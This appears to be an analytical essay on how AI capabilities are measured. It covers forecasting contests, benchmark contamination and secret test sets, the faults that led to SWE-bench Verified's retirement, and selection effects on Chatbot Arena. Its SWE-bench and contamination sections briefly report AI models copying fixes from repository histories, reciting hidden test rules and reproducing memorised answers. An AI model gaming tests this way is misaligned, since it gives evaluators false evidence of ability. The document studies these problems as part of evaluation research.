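The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. But the professionals are an imperfect baseline for comparing seasons, because the questions also changed. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions. In 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions, and it says the professionals' lead tends to be larger on these. The new mix may partly explain the bots' apparent decline in early 2025.

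The mix of question types cannot explain the later improvement, because the bots scored higher on every type. Their score rose from −14.8 to −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, from −23.2 to 3.47 on numerical questions, and from −32.9 to −5.02 on multiple-choice questions.

More predictable questions could also have narrowed the gap. If both teams give the actual outcome a probability of at least 97%, their scores on that question cannot differ by more than about three points, however much better one team is. The scores varied much less from question to question in spring 2026 than in the second quarter of 2025, which could mean that the questions had become more predictable or that the bots had caught up. In summer the scores apparently varied more again, but the average gap stayed small, which makes more predictable questions a less likely explanation.

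A second way to compare rounds is to track how an older bot ranks over time. Metaculus runs its own bots with nearly the same prompt each season, changing mainly the model. Its bot based on OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but was outside the top 20 of 173 in spring 2026. The larger field explains some of that fall, but the fall also suggests that the best bots had improved.

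A model that never changes can still get worse at forecasting, because its knowledge of the world goes out of date. If organisers assume its score fell because the questions got harder, they will overrate newer models. Metaculus's separate leaderboard for individual models therefore counts only the forecasts that a model makes in its first year there. The leaderboard sets GPT-4o's score at zero, so recent models that never overlapped with GPT-4o's first year can be compared with it only through a chain of other models.

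The professionals may change too. If they improve with practice or start using AI, the bots will appear to have progressed less than they did. The two teams also work under different conditions. In spring, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half. This does not affect the comparison between seasons if the rules stay the same, but the tie might not hold under other conditions.

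### ForecastBench relies on human forecasts from 2024

Linking results is harder in ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it holds a round of 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as stock prices. But superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, have answered only one set, in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

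ForecastBench starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Averaging these scores would favour anyone who got easy questions, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, which it calculates differently for the two halves.

For questions generated from data, it assumes that

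Brier score = question effect + forecaster effect + error

and estimates both effects from all the forecasts together. This is a close relative of the ability and difficulty model, with Brier scores in place of log-odds. If several models do worse than usual on a question, the method treats it as hard. The link to the superforecasters runs through models that answered some of the same questions as they did and others that newer models also answered.

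For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price implied a 90% chance of an event that did not happen, which gives the market a Brier score of 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, so the adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The market is the common reference because it provides a forecast for every question in every round.

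ForecastBench adds the average difficulty back to a forecaster's average adjusted score and converts the result to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define this as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The overall score is the average of the indexes for the two halves.

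*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that in the institute's own simulations the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on plain Brier scores. Simulations can show that the arithmetic works under chosen conditions, but comparisons between real rounds also depend on how the market behaves. If markets become more accurate over time, a forecaster of constant ability will appear to get worse.

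Subtracting the market's Brier score also makes forecasters look better relative to the market on sets with more hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's score on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Even an adjusted index can change when the forecasts behind it do not. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although their forecasts stayed the same. As more difficult questions resolved, the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back rose by 37%. Comparing an April index with an August one would therefore be a mistake. Comparing two forecasters on the same date avoids this problem, as does comparing adjusted scores before the conversion.

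On this scale, the best AI systems appear to have caught up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the leading system, Cassi AI's, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41). Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no named system had done before. In Dominus's later figures, its adjusted score on those questions was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' interval, based on only 57 resolved questions, ran from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so the two largely overlap.

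The institute warns that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know what kinds of data question to expect, while the superforecasters had not seen them before. It also objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and did not work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but these differences in conditions are real, and adjusting for difficulty cannot remove them.

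A high market score can also come largely from the market price rather than the system's own forecasting, because ForecastBench gives many systems a market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. By Dominus's calculation, copying these prices would have earned an index of about 70.9 in August, only 4.7 points below the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

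Giving today's models the 2024 questions would provide a direct comparison, but the answers are now public. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that information from after the forecast date can leak into such tests in many ways. ForecastBench does not ask models about events that have already been decided. It is safer to test people again, and the institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If current models answer the same questions, their comparison with people will no longer depend on a chain of comparisons going back to 2024.

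## How fixed leaderboards compare

A fixed leaderboard avoids most of the trouble of linking rounds because every system attempts the same tasks. A developer can compare this week's model with one from two years ago without anchors. The drawback is that developers repeatedly see the scores, and often the tasks too. Two large studies from before the era of large language models found that this did surprisingly little harm.

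### Reusing a test set: ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. They often chose a model's settings by its score on those pictures, so the best designs might have worked well only on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this with 10,000 new images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took photos from the same website and about the same years as the original team, and paid online workers to label them under the original instructions.

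Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed. The model in first place fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, while those in 21st and 64th place kept their ranks. The line that best fits the results, in percent, is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was one point better on the old images was about 1.1 points better on the new ones. The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. If years of tuning had only fitted the models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by using only the easiest candidate images.

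Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner test of overfitting, because Kaggle usually splits the test data into public and private parts at random, which makes them equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little overfitting, which would have appeared as a large gap between the scores. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below 1% in accuracy.

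Most of the exceptions were contests with a non-random split or a very small test set. One had 209 public and 209 private examples. AIMO 3 had 50 problems in each part, so the reassuring result may not apply to contests that small.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents several contests with large gaps as evidence that teams overfit the public leaderboard. But it selected some of them because their gaps were the largest, so they are weak evidence about the typical contest.

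Sculley and colleagues accept the results of both 2019 studies, which they say deeply surprised them. Their case against fixed tests depends instead on leakage, which the 2019 results don't settle. Developers in those studies learned about the test mainly from their scores, and each score gave them very little information. A language model's web training data, however, may include both the questions and their answers.

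*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large web collection used for training, and classed 27.7% of MMLU questions as contaminated. That does not prove that any particular model memorised them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on a test can raise a model's score. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six tests. It averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The gain varied by test, with the AIME 2025 score rising from 21.7% to 40.0% while the score on another mathematics contest stayed at 77.5%.

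### Writing new questions to match an old test

A direct way to measure contamination is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones and give both sets to the same models. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a set of grade school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their employer, Scale AI, sells training data and runs its own private tests, so it benefits if people distrust public ones.

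Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without any help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, then checked the match in three ways:

- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
- People who had to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
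- Two models released before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets.

Some models, including nearly all those in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. On ImageNet, the scores of all the models had fallen together, as one would expect if the new images were harder. Here only some models' scores fell, and people found the new problems no harder, which points to contamination. Models whose scores fell more also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, although this explained only about a third of the variation.

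The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, contamination on an easy test mainly raises the scores of weaker models. This would make models look closer in ability than they are, but the same model might still rank first.

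Leading models have more to gain from remembering the answers when tasks are harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar comparison from 2026, using 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE test. A companion test, MaxxBench, changes each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

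These drops are larger than any in GSM1k, but the comparison is weaker. The changes may have made the tasks harder, and no test like GSM1k's timed human trial rules this out. Kimi also stayed ahead, though its lead fell from 8.0 points to 5.5.

The same study has better evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen test material. While working on Terminal-Bench tasks, the model stated hidden rules. When the researchers prompted it to list its instructions instead of doing the tasks, an automatic judge found such rules in its lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for Kimi K3. For a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model's list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, which harder tasks could not explain because the instructions gave no ranges.

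### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has had problems with contamination, faulty tasks and saturation. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Three engineers examined each problem independently. Developers of leading models soon began to include their scores on it as a standard part of their announcements.

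In February 2026, OpenAI advised the industry to stop using SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

OpenAI asked at least six engineers to review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked the fixes for three.

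OpenAI's other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give the new code and the line numbers it changed. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them by accident, so a judge model checked the strongest examples for such leaks.

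OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model knew, so its evidence does not fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world programming. The correction in *BenchChecker* removed only a small part of the best submissions' scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from outside it. The difference suggests exposure to the benchmark, but the 53% shows that models can often name the right file outside the benchmark too.

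Scores then rose much further. As of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI ran almost all models in the same simple harness. It has archived the test because the scores have reached the top of the scale.

Opus 5's score of 97% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If 82 of the 500 problems were impossible to solve fairly, no model could fairly score above 83.6%. Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered some of the fixes, or guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code. The auditors may also have been too strict, since they described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible.

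A model could also find the human fix in the project's later history. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch deletes this history and blocks network access before running a model. Vals AI's description mentions isolated machines but not deleting the history.

Each of the three problems affects the scores differently and needs its own remedy:

- Contamination raises the scores of models that have seen the answers. Fresh tasks prevent it.
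- Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve the problem as described, and reward those that remember the original fix. Organisers have to find and repair them, however new the tasks are.
- Saturation leaves too little room to separate good systems. The top three on the Vals AI leaderboard are only four problems apart, too few for a significant difference even in the most favourable case. Harder tasks solve this, whether or not anyone has seen them before.

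Testing systems at the same time on new tasks addresses only contamination. A contest built on new GitHub issues, such as the Konwinski Prize, can still have faulty tests like those in SWE-bench, because both take their tests from real projects.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, it withdrew the recommendation on 8 July because almost 30% of the tests were faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for evaluating models.

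Developers can also keep an old test and remove the tasks a model seems to remember. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic did this for the headline scores of Claude Opus 4.7. This makes a single score more believable, but if developers remove different tasks, their scores no longer come from the same test.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable even when the tasks stay the same. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It reran only key models, and its main chart now leaves out all earlier results. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the simple harness and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. To keep scores comparable, a fixed leaderboard has to use the same harness throughout or rerun old models whenever the harness changes.

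### Keeping the test set secret

A secret test set tries to combine fixed tasks with low contamination. The organisers run each new model on the same hidden questions and publish only the scores. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a test's content, such as its questions and answers, from its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Organisers can disclose one without the other, and many tests are only partly secret:

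- HELM, a Stanford project that covers 42 scenarios, publishes nearly everything, including prompts, model outputs and scoring code.
- FACTS Grounding publishes half its test set. Sculley and colleagues point out that a model's scores on the two halves can then reveal whether it trained on the public one.
- *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming test written by experts, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private.
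- The US standards institute NIST hides the images in its face-recognition test but publishes its protocols and detailed results.
- Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep their questions secret and describe their tasks only in broad categories.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts of a benchmark is a reliable way to detect contamination only if both parts are large. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 24 public and 76 private tasks. For a model that solves half of each, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 12 points, so contamination would have to raise the public score by more than 20 points to be distinguishable from chance.

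Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content secret and making its design public, and compare this to the SAT, the American university admission test. The comparison is imperfect, as they admit, because a student remembers only part of an exam, while a commercial model's provider receives every question and could store it. SEAL therefore excludes models that may already have seen its questions. If organisers applied this rule strictly, most commercial developers could take each test only once, and a secret test would lose much of its advantage over one-off rounds.

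Each score also reveals a little about the hidden tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the ARC Prize had given about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Roelofs and colleagues found little harm from this kind of feedback in most Kaggle contests, but a test with only 100 tasks may be an exception.

The more serious drawback is that outsiders have to trust the organiser. If a secret test had a fault like the missing function name in SWE-bench Verified, only the organiser could find it. The organiser may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI supplies training data to the industry it evaluates, so its clients' training data could resemble its tests.

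GSM1k offered a partial remedy, a promise made at the start to publish its problems once three independently developed open models scored 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. Outsiders would eventually be able to check the work, and the problems would stay secret while they were still useful. Contest organisers could make the same promise for any tasks they hold back as anchors.

### Chatbot Arena: new prompts without a common test

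Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, falls between a fixed leaderboard and simultaneous evaluation. Visitors enter any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. New prompts arrive all the time, so memorising old ones helps less than on a fixed test. But each prompt goes to only two models, so the operators have to estimate the ranking with a statistical model.

This Bradley–Terry model has the same form as the one that links ability and difficulty across rounds, but an opponent's strength replaces a task's difficulty. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. The method needs enough overlapping match-ups to connect all the models, and it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C.

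Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million votes and found that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions of their models on Arena. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing a Cohere model less often than commercial models.

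Choosing the best of many scores favors lucky ones. To measure this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the uncertainty intervals, about 21 points on either side, overlap. That is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only its best score. If a developer tested 27 identical models with that much noise, the best would score about 21 points too high on average.

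Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues also reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but Arena rightly answered that the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

Arena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so any luck in the earlier score fades. These new votes serve the same purpose as Kaggle's private leaderboard, but they cannot remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's voters like best. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, though some of that may also have been noise. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model, and it may be good for users. But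 a ranking that compares one developer's best of 27 versions with another's only version is a poor guide to which developer builds better models.

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response didn't address this selection problem. Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That rule doesn't solve the problem if the company uses the private scores to decide which model to release.

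Arena says its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, but Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Both sides have a point about access, because rules that are open to everyone can still favour companies with many versions to test.

The researchers and Arena disagree about open models' share of the data mostly because they define "open" differently. The researchers estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data, while Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not. The researchers estimated the share of these models separately at 29.7%, which brings their total to 38.6%.

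Access to the data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so the result does not show a gain on Arena itself. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment makes a gain on Arena plausible but does not show how large it would be.

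Arena has since tightened some rules, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes a list of retired models. If a company releases a model early on Arena and wants a score at launch, it has to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Companies can still test several private versions, and they receive conversation data from those tests.

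### Kaggle's answers to the alternatives

Sculley and colleagues consider the objection that researchers publish new static tests almost daily, which already provides the steady supply of fresh tasks they want. They answer that publication effectively invalidates a static test, and that contests add the element of time. The first claim is too sweeping, since publication cannot contaminate a model that was already finished. For newer models, the damage depends on the test and the model, as GSM1k showed. But their argument is strong in one respect, because readers seldom know which scores contamination has inflated.

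Another objection is that a deadline shuts out good late entries, and accepting them is a real advantage of fixed leaderboards. The paper replies that combining submissions hardly ever beats the winner. But a combination can contain only methods that teams had used by the deadline, so this observation is not evidence about a model that comes out a month later.

The paper argues against crowd voting on the grounds that anonymous visitors cannot provide the expertise or carefully designed cases that a contest can. That is fair for research mathematics, where a visitor could not judge the answers, but visitors ask for a much wider range of things than any contest covers. The paper's list of well-designed contests also includes the WSDM Cup, in which teams had to predict votes on Arena, so its authors evidently trust those votes for some purposes.

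Some people think that public tests have lost their value and that each company should test models on its own work. Sculley and colleagues accept this for specialised uses, but argue that the field also needs shared, independent results to learn why models succeed or fail. This is a good argument for publishing results, but not for preferring contests, since a public test like HELM also provides such results. A company that runs three models on its own unpublished documents in the same week is also conducting a small organiser-run panel, which may well be more useful than any public ranking for deciding which model to buy.

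A contest also has to pay for new tasks every time, while anyone can download the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for free. At the prices Vals AI lists per task, running all 500 cost about $645 for Claude Opus 5 and $50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| | Open contest | Organiser-run panel | Secret test set | Fixed public test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Very low with new tasks and sealed execution | Low in the first test; commercial providers receive the tasks | Low at first, but grows with repeated use | Often high, and uneven between models |
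| Comparison over time | Needs anchors | Needs anchors, but organisers can easily rerun old models | Good while the tasks stay secret and the harness stays the same | Simple, but newer models may have seen the answers |
| Cost | High in every round: tasks, prizes and computing | Low with borrowed problems, high with expert graders | High to build, low for each new model | Low for each new model |
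| Outside checking | Good if organisers publish tasks and code afterwards | Good after publication, unless a developer withdraws its model | Weak until the organisers release the tasks | Best, because anyone can inspect and rerun it |
| Late entry | No | Only with a warning or in the next round | Yes | Yes |
| Range of tasks | Usually one problem with automatic scoring | Can include proofs and other work that needs expert graders, but few tasks | Any subject for which experts can write questions | Very wide, since thousands of tests already exist |
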